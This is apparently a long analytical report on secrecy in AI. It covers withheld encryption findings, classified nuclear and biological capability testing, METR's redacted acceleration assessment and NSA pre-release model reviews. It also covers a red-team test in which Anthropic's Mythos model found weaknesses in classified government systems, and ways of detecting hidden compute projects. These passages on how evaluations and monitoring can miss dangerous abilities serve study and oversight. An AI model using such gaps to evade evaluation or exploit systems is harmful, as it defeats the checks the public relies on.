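Until somebody releases a document or speaks on the record, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the NSA made such a request. Two news organisations reported a pause, but both relied on unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people. The NSA knows whether it made the request, but has a reason to deny it. The conflicting accounts could both be true if the request came from another part of the administration.

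Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that technology companies and independent experts argued that controls on research would harm national security. The headline of Constantin's article quotes one objection, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". This is too strong historically, because GCHQ kept such a monopoly for several years and the NSA and IBM kept one for much longer, but hardly anyone else was doing similar research then. A rule that bound only American companies would leave everyone else free to do the research and would stop the people most likely to warn the public.

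### Why the advice to migrate did not need the secret

Officials and companies asked the public to act on a discovery that they would not describe. The request was more reasonable because the advice was not new. The NSA (2022) had told operators of classified networks to prepare for quantum-resistant methods, and a year later it and other agencies gave similar advice more widely. NIST issued its standards in 2024. In March 2026 Google brought its recommended deadline for the switch forward to 2029. In June President Trump signed an order that set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. All of this was public before the rumours began, and quantum computers were sufficient reason to switch, so the December findings changed only how fast people should do it.

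Learning a secret helps with a decision only if some possible answer would change what one does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can replace its encryption over the next year or wait five years. Hurrying costs an extra 2 million dollars, but the company would lose 50 million if someone broke the old encryption in the meantime. Hurrying is worthwhile if the chance of such a break is above 4 percent. Two advisers who disagree about what Anthropic and OpenAI have found might put that chance at 10 percent and 40 percent, but both would recommend starting now. The company therefore doesn't need to resolve their disagreement, although the difference is large for someone estimating the probability of a disaster.

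Eavesdroppers make waiting still more costly. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has put the resulting problem as a simple inequality. Data are at risk if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to migrate > years until someone can break the encryption

If a hospital must keep its records private for ten years and needs three years to change its systems, it is exposed if someone breaks its encryption at any time in the next thirteen years, so it doesn't need to know which year that will happen. Digital signatures are a little less urgent because a forger has to break the system while people still accept its signatures, so the June order gives them a later deadline of 2031.

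Outsiders can infer something from the companies' own plans. Anthropic and OpenAI know what they found, and they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, starting with critical systems. Moving this fast is expensive, so it is better evidence of concern than a press release. The schedule also suggests that they do not expect a break within weeks. They may have had other reasons for the early date, since it would be hard to justify waiting until 2030 while urging everyone else to hurry.

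Cybersecurity experts gave much the same advice with less information. On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported their view that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt the new methods quickly. These positions are consistent because adopting the new methods is a precaution, which can be worthwhile before there is evidence of a break.

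The argument has limits. An organisation that cannot change everything at once does need the secret, or advice from someone who knows it, to learn which systems are most exposed. Some equipment keeps the same encryption for its whole working life, so replacing it early because of an unexplained warning may be very expensive. Hurried changes to security software also create new faults.

The new standards that the government was telling everyone to adopt may not be safe either. They rely partly on lattices, and Anthropic had reduced confidence in lattices two days earlier. Moving to these standards was still sensible, because the published lattice attack is impractical and requires a machine that does not exist, while the undisclosed weaknesses affect systems that people use today. But the next discovery could make the new standards the riskier choice. One precaution is to use an old method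 and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. If each had a 5 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 percent. The failures may not be independent, though, because the same AI models are searching for flaws in both methods.

The other precaution is cryptographic agility, the ability to switch quickly from one encryption method to another. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes it as the real measure of readiness, more than confidence in any particular algorithm. An organisation that can change its encryption in a week needs to know much less about what the companies are hiding than one that takes ten years.

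## Testing AI models when the evidence is classified or withheld

Anthropic and OpenAI published a conclusion about the encryption findings but withheld the evidence. Governments and developers do the same with many tests of AI models' dangerous abilities, because the evidence could help someone build a weapon or help a competitor. Outsiders then have to decide how far to trust people who have seen more of the evidence.

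### Why the graders need the secret

A tester who asks a model about nuclear weapon design may have no way of knowing whether a fluent, technical answer is correct, and the answer is dangerous only if it is. American law treats most information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government releases it. A tester without a security clearance could raise a false alarm over a wrong answer that sounds expert, or miss a correct detail that looks unremarkable.

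Only someone who knows the classified information can grade the model's answers, and that usually means the government. The questions and any correct answers from the model may also have to stay classified, since they would show a weapon builder which problems matter. The testers may be able to safely publish only a sentence on whether the model worried them. Readers would not learn how many questions the testers asked, how hard they tried, or how bad a result had to be to worry them.

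A test's result depends heavily on how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a certain class of software flaw in its first evaluation. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

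Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a reassuring verdict about misuse is sound only if the testers are better than any attacker at drawing out what the model can do. Testers can gain an advantage by using versions without safety training or by training the model further on the dangerous task. This is probably enough against amateurs but may not be enough against a government. Testers outside government cannot easily tell whether it is, because the abilities of foreign states are also classified.

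### The nuclear tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. In November 2024, Anthropic told Axios that officials had examined Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment. The company did not disclose their findings.

Anthropic published more detail in August 2025, in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. After about a year of testing, the NNSA had given the company a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an ordinary one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's technical staff, who could then learn to recognise worrying conversations without being told the secrets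 behind the list.

Anthropic used the list to generate hundreds of artificial conversations and built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. In tests on artificial conversations, it caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic summarised this as 96 percent accuracy and began running the classifier on real conversations. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA published the list of signs or the results of the classified tests.

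The artificial conversations came from the NNSA's list, so the published figures measure only how well the classifier recognises what is on that list. If the NNSA had overlooked a route to a bomb, the classifier could score perfectly and still miss anyone who followed it. Only people who know both the list and the weapon science can look for such gaps.

The test also can't rule out a low rate of false alarms, even though it produced none. If it had included 150 harmless conversations (an invented number) and flagged none of them, the actual rate could still be about 2 percent. Almost everyone who talks to Claude about nuclear subjects is harmless, so even a small error rate could produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Anthropic saw false alarms in real use when events in the Middle East led many people to discuss nuclear weapons. Reviewing those conversations together showed that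 they were about the news.

None of these numbers measures how much information about building a bomb Claude could produce, since a good classifier can work equally well on a model that has none to give. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raised a related objection in Wired in October 2025. If Anthropic had not trained the model on sensitive nuclear material, the model's failure to reveal any might show only that the material was missing, not that the NNSA's questions were thorough.

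That objection was strong for the models of 2024, but it is weaker for models that can do original research, because they may be able to use public physics to work out some of what the government keeps secret. For the same reason, the absence of secret documents from a model's training data is less reassuring than it used to be. But information is only one step toward a nuclear weapon, since a state or group with a perfect design would still need uranium or plutonium.

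### Known and novel biological weapons

Much of the science behind known biological weapons is in the open literature, so AI companies can write and grade many of the tests themselves, with help from specialists. They keep the test details private because publishing them could help someone make a weapon. The public generally sees a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards) and a judgment about whether the model has reached it.

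OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set a "high" threshold for a model that gives meaningful help to novices with basic technical training who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. Its "critical" threshold covered a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the whole process without a human. Similarly, the lower threshold in Anthropic's policy that year concerned people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, and the next concerned substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. Anthropic has since set separate thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons.

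The higher threshold is much harder to test. Specialists can check a model's advice about a known weapon against what they already know, but they have nothing to check it against if nobody has made the weapon. Making it to see whether the advice works would create the danger the test is meant to prevent. Testers have to use harmless research problems that seem to need similar skills, then judge how well the results predict the model's ability to help make a new weapon.

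According to the system card, the safety document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. This is weaker than a finding that the model could help a novice build a weapon, because a developer may apply the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model had reached the equivalent level.

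In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews new models, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

Karnofsky proposed tests that look for an easier skill that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways such tests could fail to give developers time to prepare. The gap between the two skills may be smaller than developers think, so a model could cross it between one test and the next. There may also be no gap, because a single improvement in training could produce both skills at once. Anthropic could therefore be right about Mythos 5.2 and still have little idea how close its next model will be to the dangerous skill, especially if models are improving quickly.

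### What a trial with novices found

Testing what people can do with a model's help measures the danger more directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. One group could use AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant.

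The trial is good evidence that those models could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect by chance. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 percent range for the effect of AI from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. An improvement of 6 points would have nearly doubled the success rate. The group with AI also did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant either. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

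The result also applies to models that are now well over a year old, so it does not contradict Anthropic's decision to treat Claude Opus 5.5, a much later model, as reaching the lower threshold.

The trial provides almost no evidence about whether AI helps skilled state programs, so its null result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question. Novices may fail because they lack hands-on practice, which written advice does little to replace. A state program can hire people who already have that practice, and would want a model for other work, such as solving research problems that have defeated its scientists. A model that is useless to novices could therefore be valuable to experts. The opposite is also possible, since a program with thousands of trained staff, like the Soviet Biopreparat, might gain little from advice that would greatly improve an amateur's work.

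A trial with experienced scientists would be more relevant. But the closer its tasks came to real weapons work, the stronger the reasons would be to withhold the result, particularly if the model helped the scientists.

### METR's redacted assessment

In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

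Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot retrace the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

They still have some reason to believe the conclusions. METR also wrote that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration. This criticism makes METR more credible and suggests that the company did not dictate the verdict. But METR had to work with the data that Anthropic chose to provide, so its conclusions could still be wrong. The finding may also have suited Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, because investors may like to hear that progress is accelerating.

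Outsiders can check one of METR's two main claims more easily than the other. As Anthropic releases models, anyone can measure their performance on well-specified tasks and see whether the pace of improvement has roughly doubled. AI's contribution to that pace is harder to check, because more computing power or better human ideas could also make models improve faster. Separating these causes requires records of how Anthropic does its research.

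Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that the company can meet by either observing the speed-up or expecting it. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. METR seems to think that more of the acceleration has already happened. The two positions may be compatible, since the threshold could require a larger speed-up than METR measured, but readers cannot tell how far apart they are without the redacted evidence. Anthropic's progress has probably sped up substantially, and AI is probably part of the reason. The factor of two is METR's estimate, and the public evidence alone does not establish it.

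### The NSA's review of unreleased models

METR at least published its verdict, but the US government also examines models before release, often without the public learning that a review took place.

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before their release, if the developers agree. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, the NSA took a key role in the program, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

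On 6 December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and could not fully explain why officials kept it quiet. The article does not name the models, the companies or its sources.

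At least one government restriction on a model was already public. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company complied by disabling them for all customers. VandeHei's "several" may include these two, so few restrictions may have been unknown to the public.

Two days after VandeHei's article, the NSA stated that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It described its work with the companies as a defence against foreign spies who were targeting their models, research and staff. The statement does not contradict much of VandeHei's account, because an agency could delay one model for a month and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general, and because VandeHei attributed the rejections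 to the administration as a whole. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

If VandeHei is right about the review, outsiders can test only the models that the government did not stop. An analyst who uses those models to estimate the most dangerous ability in existence will tend to guess too low, and the error grows as the government gets better at stopping dangerous models.

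### Senator Warner and the classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of advanced models before release. After The Economist quoted the remark, people on social media turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

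An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic had worked with American intelligence agencies on a test of their systems. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that the official confirmed Mythos had identified certain weaknesses within hours, but said this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the exercise as a red-team test, in which an organisation simulates an attack on itself to find its weak points.

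Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said afterwards that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes his view that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". His view is an informed guess, since he did not claim to have seen the test.

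The hearing, titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance", was before the Senate Banking Committee, according to a letter on the committee's website (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) links to a recording and reproduces Senator Elizabeth Warren's opening statement and questions, but it does not reproduce Warner's remarks. Their wording is not in serious doubt, because several news organisations quote them in nearly the same form. But the hearing record can only confirm what Warner said. He was repeating what Rudd had told him about a test that Rudd may himself have known about from a briefing, and a qualification could have been lost at any stage.

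The difference between the two accounts matters for a forecast because a model that finds a flaw has done only part of an attacker's work. The attacker still has to reach the system, use the flaw to break in and avoid detection. Classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, so testers working from inside would have skipped one of the hardest steps. It is also unclear how many systems "almost all" refers to, or how long a skilled human team would have needed.

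The public evidence supports the claim that Mythos quickly found real weaknesses in some highly protected government systems. Senator Warner and the unnamed official agree on this, although both may be relying on the same internal account. The stronger claim, that the model broke into nearly all such systems, rests on one second-hand sentence from Warner, who was arguing for a new rule. His access to classified information gives the sentence some weight, but it should not be used to estimate what an outside attacker could do with the model.

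That month, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders signed a letter asking the administration to lift its restrictions. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", and many of them regularly used other models for the same work. Although they could not check the classified test, their experience with different models on ordinary software suggests that restricting a single model would remove less of the danger than Warner's remark implied. Their opposition to the restrictions also gave them a reason to play down what was special about Mythos.

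### Trusted intermediaries and open replication

The NNSA, METR and the NSA all act as intermediaries, examining evidence that the public cannot see and reporting some of their conclusions. The alternative is open replication, in which anyone can repeat the test. Replication settled the hafnium dispute because physicists at Argonne could run the test themselves instead of having to trust Collins or the Pentagon.

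The value of a favourable verdict from an intermediary depends on how likely an unfavourable one would have been if the model were dangerous, and on whether the public would have heard about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider gives a model a 20 percent chance of having a dangerous ability. An evaluator detects the ability in 80 percent of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5 percent of those that do not. If the evaluator finds nothing, the probability falls to about 5 percent. Suppose instead that the developer hires three such evaluators, whose errors are independent, publishes one favourable verdict if it gets any, and withholds the rest. The probability should then fall only to about 11 percent, but a reader who did not know of this practice would still put it at about 5 percent, less than half the correct figure.

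Developers still have considerable control over what intermediaries can examine. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a weakness in the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly verify the final version before the model's release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had to rely on the company's word, and that such testing is of limited use when a company does not have to act on the results. It acknowledged that the new safeguards might well be sound.

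Governments can take access away too. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models cut off the British institute, one of the few foreign bodies able to give a second opinion. Even parts of the NSA lost access, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. An intermediary that depends on a company or a government for access also has a reason to avoid offending it. The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign systems, so it may find a model useful for the same abilities that make the model dangerous to the public.

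Open replication avoids these problems but is a poor choice for the most dangerous tests. The government would have to publish the questions and correct answers to let anyone repeat the NNSA's work, and publishing them would do some of the harm the test was meant to prevent. A second evaluator with the right clearances could repeat the test without making that material public. This would catch careless mistakes and make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient judge, though two agencies with the same training and list of concerns may overlook the same danger.

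The case for openness is stronger when the secret is commercial. Publishing the evidence METR saw would not give anyone a weapon, though it could help less careful developers progress faster, which would carry risks. Anthropic decides how to weigh those risks against the public's need to check the finding, and it also benefits commercially from keeping its methods private. A reader can accept that some redaction was justified and still doubt that the company should decide how much.

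## How large an AI project could stay secret

An AI capability can be secret in two ways. A well-known company may have a model it has not announced, in which case outsiders know where to look and have to judge how far ahead the company is. Or a government or company may be running a project that outsiders have never heard of, so they do not know whether there is anything to find.

### What known companies hold back

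AI companies usually use a new model internally before they announce it, so the best model in existence is probably better than the best public one. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project guessed that the delay is three to nine months. A few cases allow a rough check of his guess because the public later learned when the model existed or when work on a result began.

Buck and Anders give two older examples in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and it kept o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months.

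More recent delays have often been shorter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dates the model's first internal use to 24 February, 42 days before the company published the card. Fortune (2026) revealed the model's existence on 26 March, before the card came out, after finding a draft announcement in a data store that Anthropic had left public. In September, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and announced a solution a week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

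| Case | Known inside the company | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of main training | Release | About 7 months |
| o1 | By November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use from 24 February 2026 | Leak on 26 March, system card on 7 April | 30 days to the leak, 42 to the card |
| Navier–Stokes solution | Work began on 1 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | At most a week |
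| Encryption weaknesses | Under private discussion since the summer of 2026 | December 2026 | Roughly 2 to 6 months |

Kokotajlo's range fits GPT-4 and probably the encryption findings. It is slightly too short for o1 and much too long for the other two. But the rows measure different things. The week for Navier–Stokes is the time from starting work to announcing the result, and the model already existed and may have had the ability for some time before anyone gave it the problem.

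A company can also be slow to discover what its own model can do. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude found a new bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, after an employee who was not a mathematician told it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The first attempt produced 650 ideas, none of which worked. Neither Anthropic nor the public knew the model could find such a bound until the employee asked it to try again, and Anthropic reports that it then spent a day and a half on the problem.

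Outsiders cannot test a model that has been announced but not released. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) cites an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's leading mathematics competition but would stay unreleased for months.

The table may be missing the longest delays, as with the secret leads in codebreaking. Typical delays may also be longer than those listed, because companies like to publicise solved mathematics problems. The longest delay among the three cases from 2026 was for the one that could help an attacker most directly.

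Buck and Anders estimate that working inside a leading AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They are comparing an employee with a well-connected researcher who hears industry gossip, so the general public is probably further behind. They think competition has shortened release delays since GPT-4, because a company that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival. If one company used its own AI to pull clearly ahead, it would have less reason to hurry, and delays could grow again. Delays also hide more progress when models improve faster. If models improve twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month delay hides as much progress as a six-month delay did before.

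### Counting the chips

Even if outsiders have never heard of a project, they can look for the things it would need. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses this concentrated supply to estimate a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, a group of chips that work together.

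They start from estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing:

20.2 million chips produced − 15.7 million traced to an owner = 4.5 million left over

Of the remaining chips, about 1.12 million are categorized under China and 3.36 million belong to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that researchers could trace many of these as well, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". This is their approximate upper bound for a single secret project, if it had all of them.

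The first step is subtraction, but the next, from 4.5 million to one million, assumes that more than three-quarters of the remainder have ordinary owners. That is plausible. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, are the most important group among the other owners, who also include businesses and national laboratories. The category even includes some owners, such as Tesla, whose holdings Epoch AI can estimate with confidence. But Epoch AI has no complete breakdown, so the figure of one million is a judgment.

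The bound depends on several other assumptions:

- **Epoch AI's estimates are accurate.** They come from company earnings, analysts and press reports. An error of 5 percent in the total would be about a million chips, as many as the bound itself.
- **The count includes every chip that matters.** It leaves out unsold stock, and Epoch AI estimates chips smuggled into China separately. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude consumer graphics cards.
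- **Nobody is making advanced chips in secret.** They consider a secret factory infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.
- **None of the traced chips belong to a secret project.** Tracing a chip identifies its owner, but not where it is or what it is doing. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only 15 percent of the chips, or about 3 million.

The last assumption is the weakest. If a known company ran a secret project on its own chips, the project could be larger than the bound. In September 2026, Epoch AI began estimating how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). The estimates help outsiders judge what known companies could be doing, but not detect a developer that nobody has heard of.

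Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of an Nvidia H100 chip and one of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3. The total of 20.2 million is probably in these units, in which case there are fewer physical chips. The total is growing quickly. It had only just passed 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If the untraced share stays the same, the bound will rise with the total.

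The calculation gives an upper bound on the size of a secret project, not an estimate of what exists, because the result would be the same if every untraced chip were in an ordinary office or university.

### Why large sites are easier to find

A million H100-equivalents in one place would need about 1,000 megawatts, roughly a fifth of New York City's electricity consumption. Physical searches should therefore find a single site long before it reaches the limit set by counting chips.

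Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. They cite a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It detected every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Small sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer public records.

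| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 megawatts | Rough ceiling from counting chips |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly detectable if nobody is hiding it |
| Fewer than 10,000 | Less than 10 megawatts | Detection is much less reliable |

The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but deliberate concealment by a government would make sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe such concealment as under-investigated, so the second row is the least certain.

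Finding a building also does not reveal what the computers inside are doing. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and most data-centre electricity has gone to work unrelated to AI. Because data centres are dual-use, investigators who found every large one would still have to rule out hundreds unconnected to a secret project.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track AI chips from the factory onwards. Fewer than 20 factories make them, and the number of chips a project has is a better measure of what it can do than the size of any one building. Tracking works best for chips that have not yet left the factory, so investigators would still have to find the millions already sold.

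### Research needs fewer chips than training

A secret group could matter without training a large model, for example by discovering a better way to train one. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group working at that scale, and notes that chips and data centres are the only ingredient of AI research with a notable physical footprint.

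The study does not show that eight chips are enough to reach the frontier, because it counted innovations without establishing that the half needing little compute mattered as much as the other half. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group would need far more chips to learn which of its discoveries were useful, and that would make the group easier to detect.

Better methods also weaken any limit based on chips, because they let the same hardware do more. Suppose the computing power needed for a certain dangerous ability falls by two-thirds every year (an invented rate). A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. Its site would be difficult to hide today, but in three years satellites would probably miss it, even if searchers were as skilled as they are now. A bound of one million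 chips would also allow a project to do 27 times as much by then as it does today.

Known companies would benefit from the same progress, so a small secret project might still be far behind them. That is reassuring if the danger comes from having the world's most advanced AI, but much less so if it begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a weapon.

### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

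*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of nuclear inspectors, who have long experience with both known and unknown sites. They did very well at facilities that governments had declared. In about fifty years of standard IAEA inspections, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from an inspected site.

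IAEA inspections repeatedly missed sites that governments had not declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under inspection. Inspectors also failed to notice weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. North Korea was the exception among the seven states that pursued nuclear weapons as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Early inspections there showed that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

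The officials who designed the inspection system seem to have assumed that national intelligence agencies, not inspectors, would find secret sites and pass on what they learned. That assumption failed in Iraq. After 1991 the IAEA negotiated stronger agreements that let inspectors investigate undeclared locations. Baker found no major failure under these agreements, but they have hardly been tested. The one known case is Iran, where inspectors found traces of uranium at three suspected sites. Inspectors still rely mainly on tips from intelligence agencies to decide where to look. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished checking for undeclared work in 60 of the 132 states with these agreements.

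Baker acknowledges that a perfectly kept secret would be missing from this record, but doubts there are many. A government with a nuclear weapon gains prestige and deters attacks by letting others know, and new leaders sometimes expose their predecessors' programs. The incentive to reveal a weapon may not apply to AI, since a project trying to get ahead of its rivals could gain more by staying silent.

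AI projects are also harder to detect than nuclear ones. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, and sensors around the world picked up all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make the same division between declared and undeclared computing. They think governments could eventually check both, but most of the technical tools they propose, such as security features built into chips, still need development. The methods available now are whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence agencies, and they rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. How well a whistleblower program works, for instance, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

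### Whether anyone would notice a large project

Someone would probably notice a large secret AI project, because it needs chips, electricity and specialists, and each leaves different evidence. A government that hid a building would still have to explain where a large order of chips had gone. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to the most advanced AI research, few enough that colleagues might notice if many of the best stopped publishing. Scher also puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding secret projects. Secrets also come out by accident, as Anthropic's did within 30 days.

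That last example is weak evidence about military projects in authoritarian states. Anthropic was preparing to announce Mythos anyway, whereas Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people for sixteen years before a senior scientist defected. Future projects may also need fewer people. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over much of the research, so that only a few teams, company leaders and security staff would know about the most capable systems. That would leave fewer potential whistleblowers as the systems became more dangerous.

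On the public evidence, a single secret site with close to a million chips is very unlikely. One with 100,000 is unlikely but possible, especially in a country that outsiders cannot easily enter. A lack of public signs is weak evidence that there are no secret projects of 10,000 chips or fewer, because searches could easily miss them.

A rival government may notice a secret AI project even if the public does not, as happened with the Manhattan Project. The AI Futures Project thinks the Chinese government would probably learn of a secret American AI project. An intelligence agency that discovers a rival's project may say nothing, since an announcement could expose its source.

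## Whether access to secrets improves forecasts

In the best-known test, volunteers using public information forecast better than a system in which American intelligence analysts had access to secrets, although one would expect that access to help. Later accounts often overstated what the test had compared.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how far a forecast probability was from what happened, so lower scores are better. The scorer records the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts the forecast and squares the result. For a forecast of 75 percent, the score is (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625, if the event happens and (0 − 0.75)², or 0.5625, if it does not. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

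Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 75 percent likely can expect a score of 0.1875 by forecasting 75 percent, and 0.25 by forecasting 100 percent.

Some researchers add the squared errors for the event happening and for it not happening. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) does this for a correct 75 percent forecast and gets 0.125, twice the figure above. These scores range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so readers have to check the scale before comparing scores from different studies.

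### The classified market and the volunteers

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies launched a prediction market on their classified network. Participants used points instead of money to trade shares that paid out if an event happened, and the share price served as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

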